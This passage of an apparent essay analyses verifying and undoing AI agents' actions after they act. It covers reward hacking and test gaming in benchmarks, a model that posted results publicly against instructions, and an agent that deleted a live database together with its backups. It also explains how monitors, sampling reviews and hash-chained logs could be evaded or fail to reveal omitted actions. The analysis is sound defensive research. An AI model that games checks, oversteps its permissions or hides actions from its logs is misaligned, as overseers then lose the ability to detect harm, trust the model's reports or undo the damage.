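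Checking sooner doesn't solve this problem either. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an incident-response system that checks for harm after every step an agent takes, which brings $D$ close to zero for harm that is already visible. Under one sample rule, if code the agent has run copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no others are exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on agents that write code, operate computers or control simulated or physical bodies, the system detected more than 90% of incidents and repaired more than 95%.

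These are good results for immediate, honest errors. But each rule applies only after the agent has used a particular tool, and the check uses the current state and recent context. If a leftover script causes harm next month without the agent using that tool, no rule runs. The agent also evaluates the check and makes the repair itself, so the results don't apply to an agent that wants the harm to go unnoticed.

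### Harm that spreads through later work

While harm goes undiscovered, other work comes to depend on it. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002), in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, studied databases in which an attacker's transactions had already committed. Their algorithms undo the malicious transactions, repair the harmless ones that depended on them directly or indirectly, and leave the rest alone instead of rolling back the whole database.

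Suppose an agent changes the recorded cost of a product from $10 to $4. A pricing program multiplies the cost by 1.5, a customer orders 20 units, and an accounting program calculates the profit. Meanwhile, a clerk updates another customer's address.

| Entry | Depends on | With the false cost | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit cost | No other entry | $4 | $10 |
| 2. Selling price | Entry 1 | $6 | $15 |
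| 3. Invoice for 20 units | Entry 2 | $120 | $300 |
| 4. Profit on the order | Entries 1 and 3 | $40 | $100 |
| 5. Another customer's address | No other entry | New address | New address |

Restoring the cost to $10 leaves the price, the invoice and the profit wrong. The repair has to correct those three in order, because each depends on the one before it, and it should keep the clerk's new address. Restoring a checkpoint from before the agent's change would fix all four figures but lose the address.

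Compensation is a poor fit here because it leaves dependent transactions in place, and those later entries rest on a number that was never true. It is sensible for a cancelled flight, where the booking was real until it was cancelled.

Even a correct repair of the database may not resolve the problem, because the customer agreed to pay $120. If the shop honours that price, entry 3 should stay at $120, and the $80 loss on the order is real. Software can find the entries that need attention, but someone at the shop has to decide the correct value for entry 3.

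To find the dependent entries, the system needs to know what each transaction read, but ordinary database logs mainly record what each one wrote. The problem is harder with language models, because if an agent read the false cost this morning along with 200 other files, it is very difficult to tell which of its later outputs the number influenced. A cautious repair would treat everything the agent wrote afterwards as suspect, which could be most of a day's work.

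OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a real case of such spread. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but it also posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model. Nobody seems to have been worse off, since the method worked. If the method had been confidential or faulty, closing the post would not have affected the six submissions.

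A response that starts later therefore also takes longer, so $R$ grows with $D$. If each affected entry leads to one more affected entry a day, one entry becomes 2 after a day and 128 after a week. A team that can repair a day's damage within an hour may need several days to repair a week's damage.

Demanding faster detection can also make it less accurate. Liu and Jajodia write in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* that accurate detection usually requires a fairly long delay, especially when a detector looks for unusual behaviour. One strange transaction may be a typing error, so the detector has to wait for several to form a pattern, and the damage can spread in the meantime. Once the damage is discovered, an operator can stop the spread by freezing every record that might be affected and then releasing the clean ones, but this interrupts honest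 work and doesn't prevent damage from spreading before discovery.

### How long detection takes in practice

The best public figures on hidden activity come from computer break-ins. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The median "dwell time", the time an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, the average was 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they detected an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, they would have lost the records of roughly its first 300 days.

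Detection should be faster with an AI agent than with these intruders, because its operator knows it is there and can record every tool it uses. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases may be a closer comparison, because they obtained jobs under false pretences and their employers then gave them access. Their median dwell time was also 122 days.

The figures may also be too low, since they leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Victims often learned of the break-in from someone else. An outside party told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in 14%, because extortionists have to reveal a break-in to demand payment. An agent that hides its actions has no such reason to reveal them.

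Mandiant's data also give reason for caution about $H$. Some groups break into a network and then hand their access to a second group, which may do much more damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In a typical case, a defender who removed the first group within an hour would have acted before the hand-off in 2022 but not in 2025.

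AI companies aim for much shorter delays with their own agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident lists internal coding agents among the uses that this monitoring covers.

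The 30 minutes are a target, not a measured result, and they start when the monitor flags something rather than when the agent acts. The process begins with detectors that run on all text the model generates, so a flag may come soon after the action if they recognise the behaviour. If they don't, the 30 minutes never start. A pause only prevents further actions, so someone still has to undo the earlier ones.

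Still, if the flag comes promptly, a pause within an hour leaves about 47 hours to reverse a deletion on a service like Railway's, but it is too late for a confidential email that the recipient opens after five minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company might accept that cost because it noticed suspicious activity only six days after its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had ended.

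### Ways to widen the window

Keeping deleted data for longer is the simplest remedy. With a 14-day undo, the company with the weekly audit could reverse every deletion it recognised, and would have a week to respond. Longer retention can therefore replace more frequent audits for deletions. But it raises only $U$, and would have made no difference to the 3,000 invoices. It also means keeping data that a customer may have wanted deleted.

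Companies also have to keep checkpoints and logs long enough to cover delayed effects. If a company keeps 30 daily checkpoints and an agent added a harmful script 40 days ago, every checkpoint contains the script. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises organisations to keep logs well beyond 90 days. Older logs help investigators work out when the change happened and how far back they must go for a clean copy, though logs don't reverse anything by themselves.

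Permissions that expire deal with some of what an agent leaves behind. Mandiant recommends time limits on administrative privileges. If the file-moving agent's access ends after 24 hours unless a person renews it, nobody can use it three months later, so a forgotten account is much less dangerous. The agent can still do harm during the 24 hours. Expiry also doesn't stop code that runs under someone else's permission, such as a change to the company's own product, or a false entry in an agent's memory, which needs no permission.

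A company can review changes that have to last at regular intervals. Each audit would cover every existing scheduled program, account and memory entry, including those that passed last time. If each review has an independent 50% chance of noticing a bad entry, four reviews have a 94% chance of finding it. Real reviews are less independent, because a script that passes in March will probably pass again in April unless the validator is different or has new information. It may work better to remove every lasting change by default unless a person can say what it is for.

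The most thorough remedy is to discard the system and rebuild it from a trusted copy, which must have been out of the agent's reach. Ordinary cleaning isn't always enough. Kutscher notes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard repairs. Mandiant recommends cleaning and testing a restored system in a separate recovery environment before it goes back into use, so that staff don't bring the infection back with it.

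Like restoring a checkpoint, rebuilding loses any later work, which staff then have to recover. If they copy it all back without checking it, they may copy the harmful script too. A company can reduce this problem by giving the agent a fresh environment every day and carrying over only what the next day's work needs. An account or script left in the old environment then lasts a day at most, and the validator can concentrate on the much smaller set of files and memory entries carried over. Rebuilding doesn't undo messages already sent or remove code that customers have installed.

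## Harmful actions that pass the check

The third premise is that the validator can tell harmful results from harmless ones. If it can't, it may approve a harmful action even when it examines the action within the review window and the undo works.

### Two questions about a result

A validator can check whether an agent did what the user wanted, and also whether it did anything else. In the running example of *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a company tells an agent to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. A validator who checks only the invoice finds nothing wrong, because the invoice is correct and the database reports success.

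They also tested this on four scenarios from a public set of agent tasks, running each three times with an added reminder that the user hadn't requested. All 12 runs passed the task set's own goal checks. The reminder does little damage, but goal checks that fail to detect it would probably also fail to detect a more harmful action.

The second question is harder because it covers everything the agent could have changed. For example, few people who ask an agent to pay an invoice think to add that it shouldn't delete any accounts.

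### How often agents satisfy tests without doing the task

The validator can get even the first question wrong if it relies on a test that only approximates the request. This is common in programming, where agents write more code than people can read and developers rely on automated tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that covered each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. On tasks of under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. On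 tasks of over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning optimising a measure of success at the expense of the real goal. But an agent may also fail the hidden tests because it lacks the skill to make the features work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as reward hacking.

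*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by altering coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more on these tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. Agents probably cheat less in ordinary work, where they can usually succeed honestly.

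*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks that don't force this choice. Each model attempted each task once, with no instruction to cheat. An evaluator with access to the full record of each attempt found gaming in 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific working program, and in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, where the agent's claims may leave little trace in the code. All 17 models gamed at least three tasks. In the 51 records where the researchers could locate the start of the gaming, the median starting point was 71% of the way through, so a validator who reads only the first half of a record would miss most of the gaming.

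METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither number robust, but a validator who missed the cheating would have overestimated this length more than twentyfold.

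Test gaming falls between honest error and adversarial behaviour. The agent chooses its action to pass the check, but it may have no further goal and may not try to hide how it passed.

### Comparing the outcome with what was approved

EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, addresses both questions. Before the agent acts, the application that assigned the task makes a list, $A$, of every lasting change it will accept. EffectMatch then runs the action inside a database transaction and keeps the transaction open while it records the set $E$ of all changes the action makes, including those made by triggers. If $E = A$, the database makes the changes permanent. EffectMatch discards them all if any change is extra, missing or different, or if it can't establish that its record is complete. In the invoice example, $A$ has one change and $E$ has two, so the invoice stays unpaid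 and the notification disappears.

The agent must not write $A$ or report $E$. If it does either, as Zhang and colleagues note, the check relies on the agent's own word. Letting GoEx's model write its own test material had the same problem.

On 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, the researchers worked out $A$ in advance from the user's request. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong outcome. A simpler method, which rejects a run only when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117. In one task, a customer cancels an unshipped phone case that cost 35, and EffectMatch rejects a refund of 36. EffectMatch also accepted 27 runs in which a repeated step didn't change the outcome. In a broader test on 206 tasks, which used a saved correct run as the standard, it kept all 618 correct runs and saved no wrong outcomes.

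The researchers created the faults in these tests by altering recorded sequences of actions or their results. They also ran live agents based on DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol 108 times, half of them with EffectMatch. Every run reached the right outcome, though three had to be repeated after a software fix. These runs show that EffectMatch can let good work through, but they don't test whether it catches bad work. None of the agents was adversarial.

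EffectMatch may work against an adversarial agent because it compares outcomes rather than relying on the agent's explanations. However, $E$ must include every route by which the agent could change something. EffectMatch does not start if it finds a route it can neither observe nor block. The researchers tested five kinds of route in one database system and do not claim that the list is exhaustive.

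EffectMatch has other limits. Reading a confidential salary list changes nothing, so it doesn't appear in $E$. An application can list the acceptable changes for a refund, but it can hardly do so for a request to tidy up a large program. The strongest version of EffectMatch holds each change until the check is finished, so it isn't strictly act-then-verify. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the researchers checked changes after they took effect. EffectMatch detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the titles stayed altered.

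### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

A validator can't separate two actions that give it the same evidence. Let $o(a)$ be everything it can observe about an action $a$ by the time of the review. Its verdict is then some function $V$ of that observation. Suppose $a$ is harmful, $b$ is harmless, and

$$o(a) = o(b)$$

Therefore $V(o(a)) = V(o(b))$, so the validator approves both actions or rejects both. Randomizing the validator doesn't help, because it would still reject both with the same probability $q$. It can catch 90% of actions like $a$ only by also rejecting 90% of actions like $b$. Since $V$ can be any function, a more intelligent validator with the same observations has the same limit.

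For example, suppose a validator for a database import checks only which tables changed and how many rows were added. It can't distinguish a correct import of 200 customers from one in which a customer has the wrong name.

Zhang and colleagues measured a case of this with 38 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was clean and the other had a hidden harmful effect, but the information available before execution was identical. An approver that lets $x$ clean versions run also lets their $x$ harmful counterparts run, so it stops at most $38 - x$ harmful versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, let 8 clean versions run and stopped 30 harmful ones, exactly the limit. A comparison of the results after execution allowed all 38 clean versions and stopped all 38 harmful ones.

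This is an advantage of checking afterwards, since the two versions looked the same only before execution. But a check after execution still misses any harm the validator doesn't observe.

More observations can remove the problem. If the import's validator also sees the names, the two imports no longer look alike. Later observations can help too, because a harmful leftover script may look the same as a harmless one until it runs. By then, though, the review window may have closed.

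The remaining option is to permit fewer actions. For some outside services, EffectMatch builds the request itself from the approved outcome, so the agent can't add anything to it and the validator doesn't have to check for harmful additions. A company can also forbid an action even when it would be harmless. If no agent may keep its access to a server after moving files, the validator doesn't have to determine why an agent kept it. Such a ban also blocks some legitimate work.

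An adversarial agent has a reason to search for harmful actions that look exactly like harmless ones, whereas an honest agent will rarely find one by chance.

### Finding the evidence in a long task

Extra observations help only if the validator can find the relevant ones. A coding agent may produce hundreds of pages of messages, commands and results in one session, and the decision that matters may take up two lines.

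*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). A program that doesn't use a language model divides the agent's record or code into small pieces and keeps a reference to where each came from. For a session record, it groups together what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. For code, it groups a condition, an operation and its result. It then links related groups and passes them to a monitor, a language model that decides what a person should verify and cites the evidence.

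SilentSwap, one of the three tests, covers changes that pass a check. Each of its 100 programs contains five changes that contradict the program's documentation but pass all the existing tests. For example, a change might replace exact matching with approximate matching in a scoring program, so that the same score no longer means the same thing. Eight models tried to find and explain the changes, and EBG helped all eight find them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for locating the right lines rose from 0.56 to 0.71 for GLM-5.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 5. The gains in explaining the changes were smaller and less consistent.

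SilentSwap makes the task easier than real monitoring in one respect, because its instructions tell the monitor that there are exactly five changes.

Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to. Even with EBG, the best models cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. Without EBG, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third, where EBG added about 11 points.

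The sessions come from ordinary coding agents. For SilentSwap, Sun and colleagues inserted AI-generated changes and had people review them. Sun and colleagues chose the changes for passing the existing tests, not for escaping the monitor, so neither evaluation involves an adversarial agent.

They also added EBG to OpenAI's coding agent Codex in five research tasks, running each task once with EBG and once without. Each task had a key problem, such as a new method that seemed to beat an old one but had received a larger search budget. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with EBG and in none without it. But Codex did the reviews itself, so an adversarial agent would have been judging its own work.

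### What a catch rate can show

A validator that catches 95% of the errors in last year's incident reports will probably catch about the same share of next year's unintentional errors, as long as the agent and its work stay similar. The figure doesn't apply to an adversarial agent, which can choose the kinds of action that the validator misses most often, including kinds that are absent from the reports because nobody has ever caught them.

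Huang and colleagues found that a panel of models caught most gamed results, but missed them much more often once agents explicitly aimed to evade it. To support a claim about adversarial agents, a test set therefore needs harmful actions chosen to defeat the specific validator being tested. The people or models choosing these actions should know how the validator works and have about as much skill and as many attempts as the deployed agent would. The set should cover every kind of effect the agent's permissions allow, and its designers should report the catch rate for the worst kind as well as the average.

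It also needs harmless actions that closely resemble the harmful ones, because a validator that rejects anything unusual would otherwise get an excellent score.

To measure a validator's miss rate, someone other than the validator has to determine which actions were harmful. Huang and colleagues used language models both to confirm that a result was gamed and to review it. They point out that any gamed result that both groups of models missed is not counted, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one.

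Finally, the set has to be large enough. EffectMatch's 117 rejections come from 39 combinations of task and fault, each run three times. If those 39 were a random sample of possible faults, rejecting all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. An adversarial agent wouldn't choose its actions at random, so this bound wouldn't hold for them.

Catching fewer problems over time is also ambiguous, because a model that misbehaves without being caught produces the same monitoring record as one that behaves well. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to evade detection.

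### Reviewing a sample

Checking everything is expensive, so many operators will review only a random sample. If they review a share $r$ of actions and each review catches harm with probability $c$, the chance that $n$ independent harmful actions all go unnoticed is

$$(1 - rc)^n$$

If a review covers 20% of actions and catches 90% of the harmful ones it covers, it catches any given harmful action with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and misses it with probability 0.82. The probability that it misses ten harmful actions in a row is $0.82^{10}$, or about 14%.

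| Share reviewed | One harmful action goes unnoticed | Ten all go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 63% |
| 20% | 82% | 14% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 10% | Practically never |

Sampling is therefore much better protection against repeated harm than against a single severe act. An agent that can steal $5,000 with one refund has an 82% chance of success. If each refund is limited to $50, the agent needs 100 of them to steal that much, and reviewers first catch it, on average, at the fifth or sixth, after a loss of about $280. This assumes that they check each sampled refund promptly and stop the agent when they find a bad one. The limit doesn't cap the total loss by itself, but it makes sampling far more effective. The operator needs to review every action whose potential harm can't be limited to a small amount.

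The calculation for ten actions also assumes that the reviews are independent. If the validator never recognises a certain kind of harm, an agent that causes only that kind can act any number of times without anyone noticing, however many of its actions are sampled.

### False alarms

A check that catches more harmful actions usually also flags more harmless ones, which are far more common. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found attempts to get around restrictions, or occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own. The true rate may be higher because the monitoring may have missed some attempts.

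Sun and colleagues also measured how often monitors raise false alarms. For each of their three tests, they used 50 cases that a user should hear about and 50 that need no attention. EBG reduced false alarms in eight of nine comparisons. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 with EBG flagged 76% of the cases a user should hear about and 12% of the others. On the real coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% of the cases that needed no attention.

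Suppose a validator as good as GLM-5.3 checks 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It flags about 8 of the harmful actions and about 12,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,600 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need 1,000 hours to find those 8. A monitor's error rate on whole programs may not carry over to single actions, but for even half the alarms to be real, the validator could flag only about one harmless action in 13,000. A test with 50 harmless cases can't establish a rate that low. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take roughly 39,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

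A second validator could check the flagged actions first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 1,400 false alarms and 6 harmful actions would remain, which would take 120 hours to review. Two language models that see the same evidence will probably make many of the same mistakes, so less time would be saved.

If the reviewers have only 200 hours for the original 12,000 alarms, they can look at one in five. A harmful action that the validator flags then has an 80% chance of going unreviewed, and a person sees only about 15% of all harmful actions.

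## Logs and checkpoints an agent can reach

A validator can judge only the evidence it receives, and undoing an action requires a checkpoint that still exists. Checking and undoing therefore both depend on the fourth premise, that the agent cannot reach the log, the checkpoints or the undo mechanism.

A trustworthy log has three separate properties. It has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries. It is complete if every action has an entry. It is true if the entries describe what actually happened. Suppose an email assistant sends five messages but logs only four. If nobody alters the log afterwards, it has integrity but is incomplete. If the assistant logs all five but enters the wrong recipient for one, the log is complete and unaltered, but false.

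### How a hash chain works

A hash chain is the usual way to protect a log's integrity. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all earlier entries.

A toy version shows how this works. A shop's agent makes four refunds of \$20, \$50, \$35 and \$10. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the refund and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, this gives

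$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= 7 \times 0 + 20 = 20\\
h_2 &= 7 \times 20 + 50 = 190\\
h_3 &= 7 \times 190 + 35 = 1365 \rightarrow 365\\
h_4 &= 7 \times 365 + 10 = 2565 \rightarrow 565
\end{aligned}
$$

Now someone changes the \$50 refund to \$5. If they leave its fingerprint at 190, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 145 and notices the mismatch. If they also change that fingerprint to 145, the next fingerprint no longer matches, because $7 \times 145 + 35$ ends in 050, not 365. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later fingerprint.

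| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Rewritten refund | Rewritten fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$20 | 020 | \$20 | 020 |
| 2 | \$50 | 190 | \$5 | 145 |
| 3 | \$35 | 365 | \$35 | 050 |
| 4 | \$10 | 565 | \$10 | 360 |

The rewritten chain is consistent, so a checker who has only this log can't tell it from the original. But suppose the accounting department wrote down 565 after the fourth refund. The rewritten chain ends in 360, so accounting knows that someone has changed the log.

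In the toy version, a forger could bring the last fingerprint back to 565 by also changing the fourth refund to \$215. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, to make such a match infeasible to find. But anyone can still recalculate the whole chain, because the function is public. The log is tamper-evident against a party that can rewrite all of it only because someone else holds a copy of a later fingerprint. That copy protects only the entries up to that fingerprint. If accounting had last written down a fingerprint after the second refund, a forger could still replace the third and fourth undetected.

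In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions. They also created ten forks, pairs of histories that begin identically and then differ. In their chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before it. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry, which had no successor to store its fingerprint. Adding a fingerprint for each batch of 100 events revealed those too. Without an outside copy, the recorder detected none of the forks, because each history was consistent by itself. Comparing the forks with batch fingerprints published elsewhere revealed all ten.

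This protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds at the median, and each event needed 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Publishing a fingerprint after every 100 events on a low-cost public blockchain would cost about \$2.30 per 100,000 events. At one event a second, anyone who took over the machine could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of the log undetected, though they could also write false entries from that point on. The blockchain is meant for organisations that don't trust one another. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. A company that only wants to guard against its own agent could send the fingerprints to a server on which the agent has no account.

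The company also needs copies of the entries. If an agent deletes the log, the outside fingerprint proves that a log existed, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from it.

### Actions that leave no entry

Suppose the shop's agent also makes a fifth refund, of \$500, and writes no entry for it. The four existing entries haven't changed, so they still give 565, which matches accounting's copy. Checking the chain therefore doesn't expose the fifth refund.

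Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder protects the events it receives, but they explicitly don't aim to guarantee that it receives every event. It can reveal that a whole batch is missing, but not that a single event never entered a batch. Their perfect detection rates therefore apply only to tampering with existing entries, not to the \$500 refund.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better protection of a log, such as stronger signatures, can't reveal actions that were left out of it. The proof assumes that the audited party writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. Suppose an agent logs two emails in a month, both sent with the required approval. It may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log, its signatures and any outside copies of its fingerprints are identical in both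 cases, because the unlogged email changes nothing that anyone has signed. A rule that reads only these records must therefore give the same verdict on both, and the only safe verdict is that the records can't settle whether every email was approved.

Zhao illustrates this with invented records. A firm requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before its agent emails a document to an outsider. The agent's log for March has a valid hash chain and signature, and it lists three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account.

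The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the fourth email unexplained until there is other evidence, such as a record of which program sent it. The firm could rule out the last explanation in future by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

The gateway log is an independent record, because the agent doesn't control the system that writes it. One email shown to have had no approval refutes the claim that a person approves every email. Supporting the claim is harder, because it requires a record that would contain any unapproved email. If the agent can also send documents through a web form, the gateway log is incomplete too, even if it accurately records every email that passes through the gateway.

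### False entries in a valid chain

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain and an independent record on the same false logs in *Hearsay*. An agent's log normally comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and altered the harness to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because the harness calculated the fingerprints from the false text and nobody changed that text later. The independent record, kept outside the harness, exposed the falsification in all 28.

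This was an easy test for the outside log, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They had also falsified the logs themselves, so the result is no evidence of how often agents falsify logs. Zhao cites the test to illustrate the difference between integrity and completeness, which it does well.

The outside log records what passes between the harness and the model, and between the harness and the machine it acts on. The harness can't avoid either of these points. A program then compares this log with the harness's own. Anything found only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

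The comparison did well on harder tests, but not perfectly. Dai and colleagues set the comparison rules before starting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and only one remained after the researchers added more exceptions. They also had a model that knew the rules write 100 false entries in two rounds. The original check missed 35 of them. A stricter version, repaired after the first round, caught all 50 in the second but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs in one format.

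The 84 runs could reach the model only through the logging program, and the harness had no permission to write to the outside log. The model's provider also stored a copy of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the outside log. The operator can't change the provider's copies, so they would reveal a dishonest operator as well as a dishonest harness. For act-then-verify, where the agent is the suspect, a log under the operator's control is enough if the agent can't reach it. The outside log, as stored, took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

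An operator who finds a log entry missing can't assume that an agent hid something, because logs can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the unmodified harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of its 28 logs from the GPT-5.5 runs lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs indicated a gap.

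Careful readers still miss many altered logs, so an independent record is needed. In a separate test with a change planted in each of 115 logs, one of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as altered. A panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The same weakness affects real investigations, since no one can establish from the Hugging Face break-in transcripts alone that they are complete.

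Even an independent record can contain something false. In 14 further runs, the altered harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the outside log of messages also contained the false result. But that log also included each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

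A message log proves only that someone sent a message. Checking whether the message is true requires a record made where the action takes effect, such as the bank's statement for a refund or the gateway's delivery record for an email.

| Property | How it fails | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Someone changes or removes an entry | A later fingerprint that another party holds |
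| Completeness | An action has no entry | An independent record at a point every action must pass |
| Truth | An entry describes something that didn't happen | An independent record of the effect itself |

### The PocketOS deletion

Checkpoints need to be out of the agent's reach for the same reason as logs. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a Railway customer that makes booking software for car rental firms. Information Age reported the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, which held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane said that the newest backup he could recover was three months old and that his customers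 had lost every reservation made since then.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. The deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable", but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used. Railway has extended its 48-hour undo to all deletions and now also delays the deletion of backups.

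The deletion appears to have been a mistake. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent was trying to prevent recovery, and it didn't hide what it had done. An adversarial agent with the same token could have caused the same loss on purpose.

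PocketOS was also fortunate. On 13 April, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee told them that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Before Railway changed its policy, it hadn't promised to recover deleted data, so customers couldn't rely on it to do so.

The 48-hour undo applies to whole volumes, so it doesn't help someone who deletes data inside one. docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for help after accidentally deleting a group of tables from a live database. The user was told in one reply that this case lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case, and in another that Railway could do nothing without a backup. A company therefore has to check which kinds of deletion an undo covers and how long it lasts.

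### Keeping checkpoints usable

PocketOS lost access to its backups because one permission covered both the data and the copies. The remedy is to give checkpoints separate credentials, so that an account that can change the data can't delete them. A narrower token would have kept an agent with a test task away from the live database. But some agents have to work on the live database, and a narrower token protects the backups from them only if the backups have their own credentials.

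The agent also mustn't be able to shorten how long the company keeps its checkpoints. A version of Railway's *Backups* from before the incident allowed users to delete backups by hand. A safer system prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a fixed date. It should keep each copy for a set number of days rather than keep a set number of copies. If it keeps only the latest ten, an agent that can create copies can displace all the old ones by making ten more, even if it is only being overcautious.

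Permission to restore can include permission to delete. According to Railway's instructions, restoring a backup removes every newer one. An operator who lets an agent restore backups because restoring seems safe may therefore have given it a way to destroy the most recent backups.

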